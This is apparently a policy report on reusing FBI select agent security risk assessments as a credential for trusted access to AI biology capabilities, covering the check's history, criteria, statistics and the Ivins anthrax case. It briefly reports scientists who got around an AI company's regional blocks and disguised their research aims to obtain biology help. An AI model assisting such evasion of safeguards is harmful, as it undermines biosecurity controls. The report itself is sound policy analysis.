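# Select agent security risk assessments as a credential for access to AI in biology

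## Select agents, the FBI check and the idea of reusing it for AI

Select agents are the pathogens and toxins on a US government list. Possessing, using or transferring them requires federal registration. The list includes the bacterium that causes anthrax, the smallpox virus, and ricin, a poison found in castor beans. Anyone who wants access to them in an American laboratory must first pass a security risk assessment, an electronic records check by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). At the end of 2024, 8,902 people held a current approval based on this check, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report.

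AI companies now face a problem similar to the one that led Congress to create the check. Their best models can help with biology that is useful to both vaccine developers and attackers, so the companies withhold much of that help from the public. Some have set up trusted access programmes, which give vetted users or organisations the withheld capabilities. These programmes need evidence about the people they vet, and the federal check on people who handle anthrax is an obvious candidate.

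### Who does what

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the system through the Federal Select Agent Program. The CDC oversees agents that threaten people, and the Department of Agriculture oversees those that threaten animals and plants. Anthrax threatens both people and livestock, so both agencies regulate it. The list contains 63 agents and toxins, according to the programme's *About Us* page, and the programme reviews it at least every two years.

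An organisation that wants to hold a select agent must first register with the government's programme, stating which agents it wants, which rooms it will use, what work it plans and who will have access. Inspectors visit to verify these details before the programme issues a certificate, which the organisation must typically renew every three years. Of the 230 organisations registered at the end of 2024, 36 per cent were universities, 29 per cent were state and local government bodies and 17 per cent were companies.

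The FBI checks applicants, but the process starts at the laboratory. Every registered entity has a Responsible Official, who manages its compliance and requests approval for its staff. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* page, this official submits the scientist's name to the programme and receives a unique identifying number. The scientist fills in an FBI form and provides two fingerprint cards. The official reviews and signs the form, and the package goes to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group in Clarksburg, West Virginia. Analysts there look for anything that would make the applicant a restricted person, meaning someone US law bars from select agents because of, say, a serious conviction or unlawful immigration status.

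The FBI carries out the security risk assessment, a search of records, and reports its finding to the CDC or the Department of Agriculture. Drawing on that finding, the agency grants or refuses access approval, which permits a named person to access select agents at a registered laboratory. A scientist can get neither the assessment nor the approval unless a laboratory requests it.

After that, the laboratory controls daily access. It trains its staff, keeps the inventory and decides who can open which door. The federal rule *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments* (in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations) counts the ability to gain possession as access, so someone who can open the freezer needs approval even if they never do. When a laboratory ends a person's access, the Responsible Official must tell the government immediately and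 give the reasons.

The programme reports no confirmed theft of a select agent from a registered entity since 2003. That is encouraging, but locks, inventories and inspections (196 inspections in 2024) also protect the agents, and nobody can say how much of the record is due to the FBI check. An AI company that used the check would be adopting only one of these safeguards.

### From mail-order plague to the 2002 Act

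In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist and former member of the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, bought three vials of plague bacteria by mail order after misrepresenting why he wanted them. A court convicted him of mail and wire fraud because of how he had obtained the vials. At the time, the United States had no registration system for people who exchanged dangerous human pathogens and no federal requirement to report transfers (Federal Select Agent Program, 2023).

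Congress responded in 1996 with a law that required the health department to list dangerous agents and register the laboratories that shipped or received them. The law also required the department to keep the agents available for legitimate research and education, a condition that the journal article *Pathogen Security* singles out as important. The new rules covered only transfers, so they did not apply to a laboratory that already had a pathogen and never sent it anywhere. The FBI did not yet screen laboratory staff.

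Then came the anthrax letters. In October 2001 somebody posted four letters containing anthrax through the US mail, and 22 people fell ill, five of whom died, by the count in the Federal Select Agent Program's *Bioterrorism* history. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005), a review by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, cites an estimated cost of more than $5 billion from the disruption to business and government. (The FBI later blamed the letters on a scientist who worked with anthrax at a US Army laboratory.)

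Two laws then created the present check. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 listed the facts that make someone a restricted person. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 (the Bioterrorism Act) set up the process for checking for those facts. It barred laboratories from giving anyone access to select agents until the government had approved that person based on a security risk assessment by the Attorney General, who delegated the job to the FBI. It also required laboratories to register for possession as well as transfer, and gave the Department of Agriculture powers to match the health department's. The first regulations took effect in February 2003, and the unit in Clarksburg opened that April.

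### Why AI companies want to know who is asking

In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, explained its own restrictions in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It wrote that its Claude Fable 5 model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user significant help that they would not find elsewhere. Good and bad requests can look the same, because someone who intends harm can describe their work in the same terms as a legitimate researcher. Makers of live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

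Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen each exchange, set so broadly that they sent almost any biology question to a less capable model. A revision in August cut these diversions by about 85 per cent, which mostly helped students, clinicians and people with health questions. It helped working biologists much less, because requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

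OpenAI also acknowledges, on its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page, that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" with beneficial aims. One such researcher complained on OpenAI's community forum, in a post titled *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. The writer accepted the need for safeguards but objected that ordinary academic work was meeting blanket refusals, and that selected institutions were getting access while scientists in Brazil and elsewhere were not. This single complaint doesn't show how common the experience is, but it describes the friction that any access rule has to limit.

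Better classifiers would help only up to a point, because the right response to some questions depends on who is asking, which they can't determine from the text. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has tested 52 AI models on questions it sorted by risk. Its *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* includes a group of questions about material that a model should withhold from the general public but provide to verified researchers.

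A scientific career doesn't establish a person's intentions either. In September 2026 The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reported that Anthropic had banned accounts associated with scientists' research but remained uncertain about the scientists' aims, even with access to their conversations. One of them had asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic said the scientists had got around its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work.

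### The attraction of a check that already exists

*Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023) drew on the select agent programme for lessons about licensing the companies that develop AI. Reusing the FBI check is a narrower idea. An AI company would count an individual scientist's existing approval when deciding whether to give that scientist fuller access.

Cost is part of the appeal, because the government has already checked everyone with a current approval and an AI company would not have to build an investigative unit to repeat the work. The fee mentioned in the FBI's instructions for the application form is the one that local police usually charge for taking fingerprints.

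The check's second advantage is that it uses fingerprints, so analysts can search for a person's records whatever name the person gives. This is a better starting point than an uploaded photograph of a passport. But the fingerprints identify the scientist to the FBI, and an AI company would still have to establish that the person using an account is the one who was fingerprinted.

The records the FBI can search are probably the strongest argument for reusing its check. A company can search public court files or pay a commercial firm to do so. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), the unit's analysts also search immigration files, military biometric data, mental health records from the defence and veterans' departments, and classified FBI databases that cover continuing federal investigations. Private companies can't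 see most of these records. If a scientist were under investigation for links to a terrorist group, a company's own vetting would very likely miss it.

### Four things a credential might show

Passing the check does not show that a person is trustworthy in general. "Trusted" can mean at least four things, and a credential that is good evidence for one of them may be no evidence for another.

The simplest is identity, that the person is who they say they are. Everything else depends on it, because a clean record is no use to a company if it belongs to someone other than the user.

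The security risk assessment shows only that a search of certain records found no disqualifying facts about the applicant, so a person planning a first offence will pass. The FBI's analysts do not interview applicants' colleagues or judge applicants' character as part of the records search. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General observed in 2005 that the analysts have limited discretion because the legal criteria are so specific.

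The federal rule requires people with access to select agents to have appropriate education, training or experience, but this requirement is separate from the FBI check. Evidence of a legitimate purpose comes mainly from the laboratory, which has to describe its planned work when it registers. An access approval is therefore backed by some evidence of purpose, but only for a project in a particular building. A scientist approved to work on a brucellosis vaccine might ask an AI model about influenza at home, and the government would have reviewed nothing relevant to that question. AI companies tend to ask about purpose directly. On OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* form, for example, applicants must give a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Competence alone would be an odd reason to grant access, because the people best able to use a dangerous answer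 well are also among those best able to misuse it.

The last is whether the person is still trusted today. Access approval lasts for three years at most, and people can lose jobs, commit crimes or change their minds in that time. The FBI monitors approved people for later arrests, and the Responsible Official reports when a laboratory ends someone's access. This information goes to the government, so a company that saw proof of approval only when a scientist signed up would not learn about a later arrest or loss of access unless someone built a channel to pass the information on.

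### Requiring a credential and accepting one

How much these gaps matter depends on how an AI company uses the credential. The company could require an access approval from everyone who wants its restricted biological capabilities. Or it could accept the approval as one of several ways to qualify, so that a scientist without one could still get access through, for example, an employer's application or a review of a specific project. Supporters and critics of reusing the FBI check may well have different versions in mind.

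Whether requiring the credential is worthwhile depends heavily on coverage, the share of legitimate users who hold it. If coverage were, hypothetically, 10 per cent, the rule would turn away nine legitimate users for every one it admitted, and the check would have to add a great deal of security to justify that. Scientists abroad would have particular trouble getting the credential, since the FBI accepts applications only from people who are physically in the United States. American biologists whose employers hold no select agents would also have trouble, because they have no Responsible Official to make the request.

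If a company accepts the credential as one of several routes to access, low coverage matters much less than it would under a requirement, because people without the credential can still apply another way. But the security gain is also smaller, because an attacker can choose the easiest route, and a rigorous FBI check on one route doesn't fix a careless review on another. An accepted credential only has to be at least as good as the alternatives, which is a much lower standard than a required one has to meet. A company could also require the credential for a few of the most dangerous capabilities and offer several routes to the rest.

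Either arrangement needs a portable credential, meaning proof of a completed check that organisations other than the one that requested it can verify and rely on. Access approval began as permission for a named person to work with select agents at a registered laboratory. Its usefulness as a credential for AI access depends on how much an AI company can learn from it about the holder, whether the company could verify it at all, and how many of the biologists with good reason to use these models have it.

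## What the FBI check examines and whom it rejects

Suppose a university with a registered laboratory hires a postdoctoral researcher to work on brucellosis, a livestock disease that people can also catch. The university's Responsible Official requests her access approval by adding her to the university's registration in the Federal Select Agent Program's online system, which generates her identifying number. According to the program's *FAQ*, she keeps the same number if she moves to another laboratory. If she already has one from an earlier job, the official obtains it and enters it.

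She then fills in FBI form FD-961. She has to give her Social Security number, all her email addresses, every state she has lived in since she turned 18, and every citizenship she holds or has renounced. She also supplies a passport-style photograph with her fingerprint cards.

The most important part of the form is a set of nine questions, one for each legal category that would bar the applicant, such as being under indictment or using illegal drugs. She can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and must provide a written statement and supporting documents for any "yes" or "unsure". She and the Responsible Official discuss any problems before the official signs the form. Knowingly giving a false answer is a felony, and the FBI warns applicants that it can bring up to five years in prison.

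The check isn't a great burden. The FBI's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submission* (2024) estimates that an applicant spends about 90 minutes and $22, with most of the money going to the photograph, and that each check costs the government about $266. In 2024 the FBI still couldn't accept electronic fingerprints, so new applicants had to mail the form and fingerprint cards to West Virginia. People renewing an approval can email the form and don't normally have to give fingerprints again.

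In Clarksburg, a lead analyst in the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group assigns the case to a colleague, who searches the records and checks whether the researcher falls into a barred category. The FBI emails its findings to the health and agriculture departments every week. The CDC or the Department of Agriculture then records its decision in the online system. If the university needs her urgently, the Responsible Official can ask the programme to speed up the process. Valid reasons include a public health emergency, national security and a short visit by a prominent scientist.

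### The records the analysts search

The analysts search some records by fingerprint and others by name. According to the FBI's 2024 presentation, the fingerprint searches start with the bureau's national system of criminal and civil prints, then cover Defense Department prints, Canadian police prints, and immigration and terrorism data at the Department of Homeland Security.

Besides immigration, mental health and classified files, the name searches cover arrest and court records, outstanding warrants, and incident reports, which can include complaints and traffic incidents. They also cover the no-fly list, other terrorism information, and a file of people the government has refused permission to buy a gun.

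Analysts also look up statutes on court websites and Westlaw, a legal research service, because some of the categories depend on the maximum sentence the law allows for an offence, which an arrest record may not show.

The FBI monitors for later arrests through the fingerprint system, which notifies the unit automatically. It also enrols all foreign-born applicants, including naturalised Americans, in a Homeland Security service that sends an alert when their fingerprints turn up in that department's system again.

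The searches have gaps. Convictions in foreign courts count against an applicant, but the FBI's list of searches includes criminal records from only one foreign country, Canada. If the researcher had spent ten years in Brazil, a conviction there might well not come up unless she declared it or another agency had recorded it. Mental health records are also incomplete. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General heard in its 2005 inspection that some institutions were reluctant to share patients' histories with the FBI. Someone who uses illegal drugs in private and has never had trouble with the police can probably pass by lying on the form.

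### The nine categories of restricted person

Section 175b of the federal criminal code lists the categories of restricted persons and makes it a crime for anyone in them to ship, transport, possess or receive a select agent, according to the text reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Possession by restricted persons*. The approval check therefore looks for people who would break the law simply by having the material. The table pairs each category with the explanation the FBI gives applicants.

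| Whom the law bars | What counts |
|---|---|
| People under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison | Formal charges by a prosecutor as well as by a grand jury |
| People with a conviction for such a crime | The maximum possible sentence matters, even if the court imposed only probation. Expunged and pardoned convictions don't count. |
| Fugitives from justice | People who have left a state to avoid prosecution or to avoid testifying |
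| Unlawful users of controlled drugs | Current use, which the FBI can infer from a conviction or a failed drug test in the past year |
| Foreigners unlawfully in the United States | Illegal entry, an expired stay or a breach of visa terms |
| People "adjudicated as a mental defective" or committed to a mental institution | Findings by a court or similar authority, and involuntary commitment. Voluntary admission doesn't count. |
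| Nationals of a state sponsor of terrorism who are not permanent US residents, and anyone acting for such a state | The State Department decides which countries are on the list |
| People with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces | Lesser discharges, such as one for bad conduct, don't count |
| Members of terrorist organisations and people acting for them | Groups the government has designated, and any group of two or more people engaged in terrorist activity |

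Marijuana is legal in many states but still illegal under federal law, so a scientist who used it legally under state law within the past year can fail the check. A work permit doesn't satisfy the immigration rule. The FBI tells applicants that a permit gives them the right to work in the United States but not legal status, which requires a valid visa or permanent residence.

Only two of the categories are directly about people who might use a pathogen as a weapon. These are membership of a terrorist organisation and acting for a government that sponsors terrorism.

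A serious conviction is weaker evidence, because the category covers both armed robbers and tax evaders. It does sometimes exclude someone who should be kept out. Larry Wayne Harris's fraud conviction for the way he bought plague bacteria would bar him from a select agent laboratory today, unless it had been pardoned or expunged. But he was convicted only after he had received the vials. An indictment or flight from justice has similarly limited value as evidence.

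The other categories have little to do with misusing biology. An expired visa, a dishonourable discharge or an involuntary stay in hospital twenty years ago is poor evidence that someone wants to start an epidemic. Laboratories can still have reasons to exclude some of these people. For example, someone who is intoxicated at work might drop a flask or leave a freezer unlocked. This reason mostly doesn't apply to someone typing questions to an AI model.

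The list looks less odd alongside federal gun law, which has close equivalents of seven of the nine categories. The other two concern terrorism and its state sponsors. Congress adopted the original list in October 2001, during the anthrax attacks, and probably found it quicker to adapt existing rules than to work out how to identify a dangerous biologist. An AI company that relied on the check would also adopt those choices, including the ones about drugs and mental health.

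### The nationality bar

The rule on state sponsors of terrorism is the only one that can exclude people purely because of their citizenship. The FBI's 2012 *Supporting Statement* listed the countries as Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. The State Department changes the list from time to time, and the version the FBI gave applicants in 2023 included North Korea.

The rule makes no allowance for evidence about the individual. Under the 2012 list, an Iranian doctoral student on a student visa could not pass, even if she had a clean record and opposed her government. An Iranian with permanent residence could pass, and so could a naturalized American citizen born in Iran.

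The nationality rule also leaves out most countries. Neither China nor Russia was on the 2012 list, so their citizens could pass if they were lawfully in the United States and nothing else counted against them. The rule would not stop a government outside the list from sending someone to obtain a pathogen. An AI company worried about foreign weapons programmes would have to decide for itself how to treat users from such countries.

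The second half of the rule depends more on conduct. It applies to people of any nationality, including Americans, who act for the government of a listed country or under its direction.

### Refusal on suspicion

The grounds most relevant to misuse lie outside the list of restricted persons. The Federal Select Agent Program may deny, limit or revoke someone's access if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects them of any of the following:

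- committing one of the offences that federal law treats as terrorism, which include biological weapons crimes
- knowing involvement with a group that engages in terrorism or in intentional crimes of violence
- being an agent of a foreign power.

This standard is far easier to meet than one that requires a conviction. An agency needs only a reasonable suspicion, even if nobody has charged the person with a crime. The standard also covers agents of any foreign power, which partly makes up for how narrow the nationality rule is.

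The programme must refuse restricted persons, but it now treats these three grounds as discretionary. In 2005 the DOJ Office of the Inspector General said the FBI had to restrict anyone who met them. The programme can also refuse access whenever it judges this necessary to protect public, animal or plant health, which gives it some room to act on concerns that fit none of the categories.

The FBI check depends on somebody having already noticed the person. Analysts can find a suspicion recorded in a federal file, but they don't look for new ones.

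### Eighteen refusals in 2024

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program granted 4,210 approvals, and the FBI identified 18 people as restricted. Seven were in the United States unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three were unlawful drug users, one had a mental health adjudication and one was under indictment. None was restricted for belonging to a terrorist organisation or working for a state sponsor of terrorism. The FBI had identified between 10 and 30 restricted people in each year from 2015 to 2023.

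The 18 rejections out of 4,228 decisions give a rejection rate of about 0.4 per cent. This figure is rough because the 4,210 approvals include second approvals for people who work at more than one laboratory, and these don't need a new FBI check. The FBI received 3,007 applications in the 2023 financial year. If it received about as many in 2024, the rate per check was nearer 0.6 per cent. Between 2003 and July 2024, 88,536 checks led to 500 restrictions, also about 0.6 per cent.

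Renewals also lower the rejection rate, because people who are renewing have passed before. They made up about 65 per cent of applicants in the 2020 financial year. If their share was the same in 2024, and all 18 restricted people were applying for the first time, the rejection rate among first-time applicants would have been between 1 and 2 per cent.

The numbers don't support the conclusion that the check does almost nothing, or that it stops about 18 dangerous people a year.

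The 18 may not have been dangerous. The FBI warns that if a foreign scientist's form arrives before the scientist enters the United States, the immigration search will find no record of legal entry and the FBI will classify the applicant as unlawfully present. Some of the seven immigration cases in 2024 could have arisen because laboratories sent the forms too early. The published totals don't separate such mistakes from real violations.

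Many unsuitable people also drop out before the FBI reaches a decision. A laboratory may turn down a candidate at interview, and a candidate who reads the nine questions may decide not to apply. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that applicants or their laboratories had withdrawn 1,080 requests by the end of 2004, compared with 72 that ended in a restriction. Many of the withdrawals presumably happened just because people changed jobs, and the inspectors didn't record how many applicants withdrew because they expected to fail.

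Deterrence is even harder to measure. The statistics omit anyone who wants anthrax for an attack but doesn't apply because the FBI would take their fingerprints. An attacker with a clean record is counted as an approval. One would expect a rejection rate of 0.4 per cent whether the check had scared off every would-be attacker or none had ever considered applying.

An AI company therefore can't use this figure to estimate how much safer the check would make its models. The figure does show that few people who reach the end of the process fail it, so a rule that accepted existing approvals would admit almost everyone a select agent laboratory had put forward. Much of the screening may happen earlier, when the laboratory chooses those people.

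### Appealing against a restriction

Restricted people can appeal in writing within 180 days and must explain why the decision is factually wrong. They remain restricted during the appeal. Four people appealed in 2024, and all lost.

Appeals succeeded more often in the early years. By January 2005 the FBI had handled 20 appeals and reversed six of its decisions, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. In at least one case it lifted a restriction that it had upheld on an earlier appeal. People with old felony convictions could win an appeal by persuading a state or local government to expunge the record.

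The test is mechanical. A chemist with a thirty-year-old conviction for car theft could bring a dozen colleagues to vouch for her and still be restricted, because the question is whether the conviction stands. If a state court wiped it from her record, the FBI would no longer have a reason to restrict her. This helps anyone reusing the result, since two analysts looking at the same records should reach the same answer, but it also means that nobody assesses the person as a whole.

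### The delays of 2003

When the new rules took effect in 2003, the government had to check everyone already working with select agents at about the same time. Applications were due on 11 April, and laboratories had until 12 November to get their staff through the check. By the April deadline, the FBI had received only 1,108 of the 9,720 applications it would receive by November.

Some forms came late, and about 41 per cent of the applications arrived with something missing or unusable, often the fingerprints. On 31 October, twelve days before the deadline, the FBI replaced its 18 experienced temporary staff, borrowed from the unit that checks gun buyers, with nine permanent employees who needed training. Its capacity fell from about 1,200 checks a month to 500. Some cases were also slow because many state and local courts kept their records on paper, and collecting everything needed for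 a single decision could take up to six months.

When the deadline came, 3,855 applications were still pending. The government had expected this and had changed the rules nine days earlier to allow people with complete applications provisional access until the FBI finished checking them. This let a good deal of research continue, but it also let some people work with select agents before their checks were complete. Another 908 people whose applications were still incomplete got no provisional access.

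The FBI caught up over the following months. By June 2004 it had 401 cases pending and was routinely finishing applications within 45 days. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General inspected the unit because of complaints about the backlog, and concluded in its March 2005 report that the FBI was managing the work effectively.

They also found that the check had filled a gap. Before the 2002 Act, fewer than half of the country's laboratories ran background checks on staff with access to select agents. About 80 per cent of research institutes and commercial laboratories did, but fewer than 20 per cent of state and university laboratories, and most of those checks covered only criminal records. The FBI check set the same minimum standard for all laboratories.

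The government has tightened the check since 2005. In 2011 it cut the term of an approval from five years to three, after a review of laboratory security that President George W. Bush ordered in 2009. Inspectors counted eight categories of restricted person in 2005. There are now nine, because the law has added members of terrorist organisations. The law has also extended the rule on state sponsors of terrorism to people of any nationality who act for those states. In 2005 the FBI rechecked people's fingerprints every three years, but it now gets automatic notice when one of them is arrested.

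The unit remains small by the standards of the AI industry. It received 3,007 applications in the 2023 financial year, about a quarter fewer than the 4,005 in 2011. If AI companies required the check, and Congress let biologists apply without going through a laboratory, tens of thousands of extra applications could arrive within months. In 2003, fewer than ten thousand applications were enough to cause queues.

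### What the check leaves out

During the rollout, the Defense Department asked the government to exempt 400 of its people who already held security clearances, arguing that a second check was redundant. The government refused because the law allowed no such exemption. The request led the inspectors to compare the FBI check with the investigations required for a Top Secret clearance and for a moderate-risk federal "public trust" job.

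The FBI check for select agents covered the bureau's classified files, a terrorist tracking database, detailed immigration records and veterans' mental health records, which the other two investigations didn't routinely search. But investigators for the other two interviewed the applicant, spoke to references, pulled credit reports and confirmed where the person had worked, lived and studied, none of which the FBI check included. This limit comes from how the FBI does the check rather than from a lack of permission, since applicants today still sign a consent form that would let the Justice Department gather financial information and question people who know them.

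The FBI does not check education, which matters because an AI company could easily mistake the approval for a scientific qualification. The Responsible Official enters people in the Federal Select Agent Program's system under job categories that include janitorial, maintenance, IT and shipping staff as well as laboratory scientists. They all go through the same search and can pass it without knowing any microbiology.

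The FBI doesn't assess the purpose of a project, since the Federal Select Agent Program reviews that. A researcher would get the same FBI result whether she planned to test a vaccine or to study how bacteria resist antibiotics. Laboratories also change their plans often. In 2024 the programme approved 126 amendments that added research aims and 551 that modified existing ones.

Employers must assess the behaviour of staff who work with Tier 1 agents, the ones judged most open to deliberate misuse, but this suitability assessment is in addition to the FBI check, not part of it.

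The check also does not cover how a person uses AI, and the form has no question about it. The researcher has to list her email addresses, but nothing in the FBI's account of its searches suggests that analysts ask AI companies about accounts linked to those addresses. If a company banned her for repeatedly trying to get instructions for making a virus more contagious, the ban would be in that company's own records. Analysts search the FBI's files on current cases, so they might learn of the ban if the company reported her and the FBI opened an investigation. Without a report, the FBI could clear her the day after the ban, with both organisations following their own rules.

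## Bruce Ivins and the checks added for the most dangerous agents

Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, had been a government scientist for more than twenty years. He worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland. His case started an argument about how closely laboratories should watch their staff, and some laboratories now have to do much more than send in an FBI form.

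### The case against Ivins

Two of the letters went to news organisations in New York and were postmarked 18 September 2001. Two more, to the senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy, were postmarked 9 October. FBI agents and postal inspectors spent seven years on the case and made at least preliminary inquiries about 1,040 people, according to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

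All the spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated in Texas in 1981 and sent to the Army institute. In 2007, investigators used genetic tests developed for the case to trace the spores to a flask labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. They then examined everyone with access to the flask, or to samples Ivins had sent to two other laboratories, and ruled out everybody except him.

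The rest of the case was circumstantial. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was not his habit, and he couldn't explain why. His vaccine programme was in trouble before the attacks and recovered after them. The envelopes resembled stock sold at the post office near his home. The sender used a mailbox in Princeton, outside an office of a sorority that Ivins had been obsessed with since college. He had burgled the sorority's houses twice.

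Prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment when Ivins killed himself in July 2008. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, and no court tested the evidence against him.

### How far the science supports the case

The Department of Justice wrote that investigators had "conclusively" identified the flask as the parent material of the spores. But the FBI had requested an independent review of the science in 2008, which became the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Its main finding was that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from.

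The reviewers also found that the flask was not the immediate source of the powder, in a passage quoted in emptywheel's blog post *FBI Stalkers Are Likely Bioterrorists* (2011). If the powder came from the flask, somebody had grown new spores from it in at least one further step and purified them. This is compatible with the government's account, since the flask could still be the parent material. But it means the government also has to show that Ivins had the time and equipment to grow the new spores.

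The review covered the biology, physics and chemistry. According to a summary from the National Academies, the council's parent body, the committee did not examine handwriting, fibres, fingerprints or the FBI's behavioural evidence. The review therefore did not establish whether Ivins was guilty.

The traditional forensic work didn't help much either. Investigators found no fingerprints on the envelopes, and the fibres matched nothing from their searches. They also compared the letters with sample pages from photocopiers near every known laboratory that held virulent Ames anthrax, and found no match.

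Suspicious behaviour had already misled people in this investigation. In 2002 the FBI's interest in another scientist, Steven Hatfill, became widely known. He had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats anthrax, but he was taking it for a persistent infection. The FBI eventually excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms that held the flask.

Ivins remains the strongest known suspect, but the case against him falls short of proof. Even if the FBI was wrong about him, the spores probably came from a laboratory, with the help of someone who worked in one, because nobody has recorded another natural outbreak of the Ames strain. His guilt therefore matters less for laboratory security than for the argument about vetting, because people who want employers to look into scientists' mental health rely heavily on the details of his life.

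### The checks Ivins had passed

Ivins could not have passed the FBI's security risk assessment before the 2001 anthrax letters, because Congress created the assessment in response to them. Defence staff were not exempt, so he would have needed an access approval to keep working with anthrax after 2003. If he got it in the usual way, the FBI approved a man it later named as the anthrax mailer.

An Army spokeswoman told CBS News that the military had run its own background checks on laboratory workers at Fort Detrick since at least 2001, gave Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, and did not have to reinvestigate people periodically until 2009. Reviewers also apparently criticised a 1987 form on which Ivins had put question marks beside some questions, according to another post on the same blog, emptywheel's *New Standard for Justice* (2011). These accounts do not establish what clearance,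 if any, he held when the letters were posted.

The Army took away Ivins's access to the Ames strain in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house. It suspended him from all its laboratories in March 2008 because he had not promptly reported an accident.

If the FBI check had existed in 2001, Ivins would probably have passed it. Voluntary psychiatric treatment doesn't disqualify anyone, and neither does a burglary that never led to charges. Involuntary commitment can make someone a restricted person, but Ivins wasn't committed until July 2008, after he had threatened in group therapy to kill co-workers.

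### What the behavioural panel found

In July 2009 federal judge Royce Lamberth authorised a study of Ivins's mental health and its lessons for preventing another attack, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Amerithrax Case* (2011). The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel had nine members, most of them psychiatrists, and could read his sealed treatment records.

The panel concluded that Ivins should never have had a clearance or worked with dangerous pathogens. PBS's *Secret Reports With Security Spotty Many Had Access to Anthrax* reported that he already had a diagnosable mental illness when the Army institute hired him in 1980. He left it off his medical forms, and officials did not follow up on his troubling behaviour, according to The Washington Times (2011). Good Morning America's *Report 2001 Anthrax Attacks Preventable* quoted the panel's finding that evidence of disqualifying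 behaviour was "readily available in the medical record". The panel also credited his psychiatric commitment in 2008 with preventing a mass shooting, according to Lawfare.

A professional who treated Ivins wrote in court papers that he had a history of homicidal threats and plans going back to graduate school. Ivins had also told a co-worker about paranoid, delusional thoughts and a fear of losing control of his behaviour. At least one colleague and several clinicians therefore knew of warning signs that were apparently unknown to the people responsible for his access.

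But the panel was working in hindsight, studying one man whom the FBI had already named, and it had no comparison group of scientists with similar histories who had never hurt anyone. A commentary in The Hospitalist pointed out that most of the panel's behavioural experts were not board-certified forensic psychiatrists, and warned that Ivins's distasteful traits might persuade readers of his guilt.

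The panel complained that officials had failed to pursue specific warning signs about a specific employee. That is a much more modest and more convincing claim than saying a questionnaire could pick out the next attacker, which the panel didn't say. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that there is such a thing as a bioterrorist profile.

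### The argument over stricter vetting

The main policy argument, in 2009 before the panel reported, was over whether every select agent laboratory should have to run a personnel reliability programme like those the government uses for people who work with nuclear and chemical weapons. These programmes can include interviews with references, full medical records, psychological tests, drug tests, polygraphs and credit checks, followed by regular reassessment. The armed forces already ran one for biology. It covered 706 laboratory staff, all but 80 of them in the Army, according to a Defense Department presentation to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2008).

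*Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, opposed a national personnel reliability programme. The board listed desirable traits, including emotional stability and freedom from vulnerability to coercion, and then looked for ways to measure them. It found little evidence that the available assessments could identify a malicious insider, and no objective way to turn their results into a decision. For example, a credit check may show that a graduate student has large loans and a professor has none, but that difference mainly reflects their ages rather than their reliability.

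The board also worried that talented young researchers might choose a field with fewer intrusions, and that laboratories might lose work to countries with looser rules. It added that controls designed for plutonium don't suit pathogens, because most pathogens occur in nature and a thief can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample.

These points are reasonable, but the board judged the threat from insiders without the details of the most important case. It acknowledged that nobody had briefed it on what the anthrax investigation had found about personnel reliability.

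A committee of the National Research Council (2009) reached similar conclusions later that year. It wanted to keep the FBI check but let people who failed it appeal based on the circumstances of an old offence, as well as on factual errors. Both bodies placed the most trust in laboratory leaders who know their staff and in colleagues willing to speak up.

Supporters of stricter vetting thought this relied too much on good will. Palk's *Report calls for USAMRIID computer security review* (2009) reported that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had called insiders the biggest security problem at military biological laboratories. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Report of the Working Group on Strengthening the Biosecurity* (2009), written with other federal departments, called for the government to require employers to monitor staff continuously, with supervisors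 accountable for the monitoring and staff reporting on themselves and one another.

The 2011 panel gave supporters of the added checks their best reply to doubts about testing. A clinician's record of homicidal plans is far stronger evidence than a score on a personality test, and an employer that never asks for the record can't act on it. But people who expect their employer to read their psychiatric notes may stop seeing psychiatrists. Ivins hid his illness from his employer, and his threats in 2008 became known only because he sought treatment.

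### Why tests do badly at finding rare people

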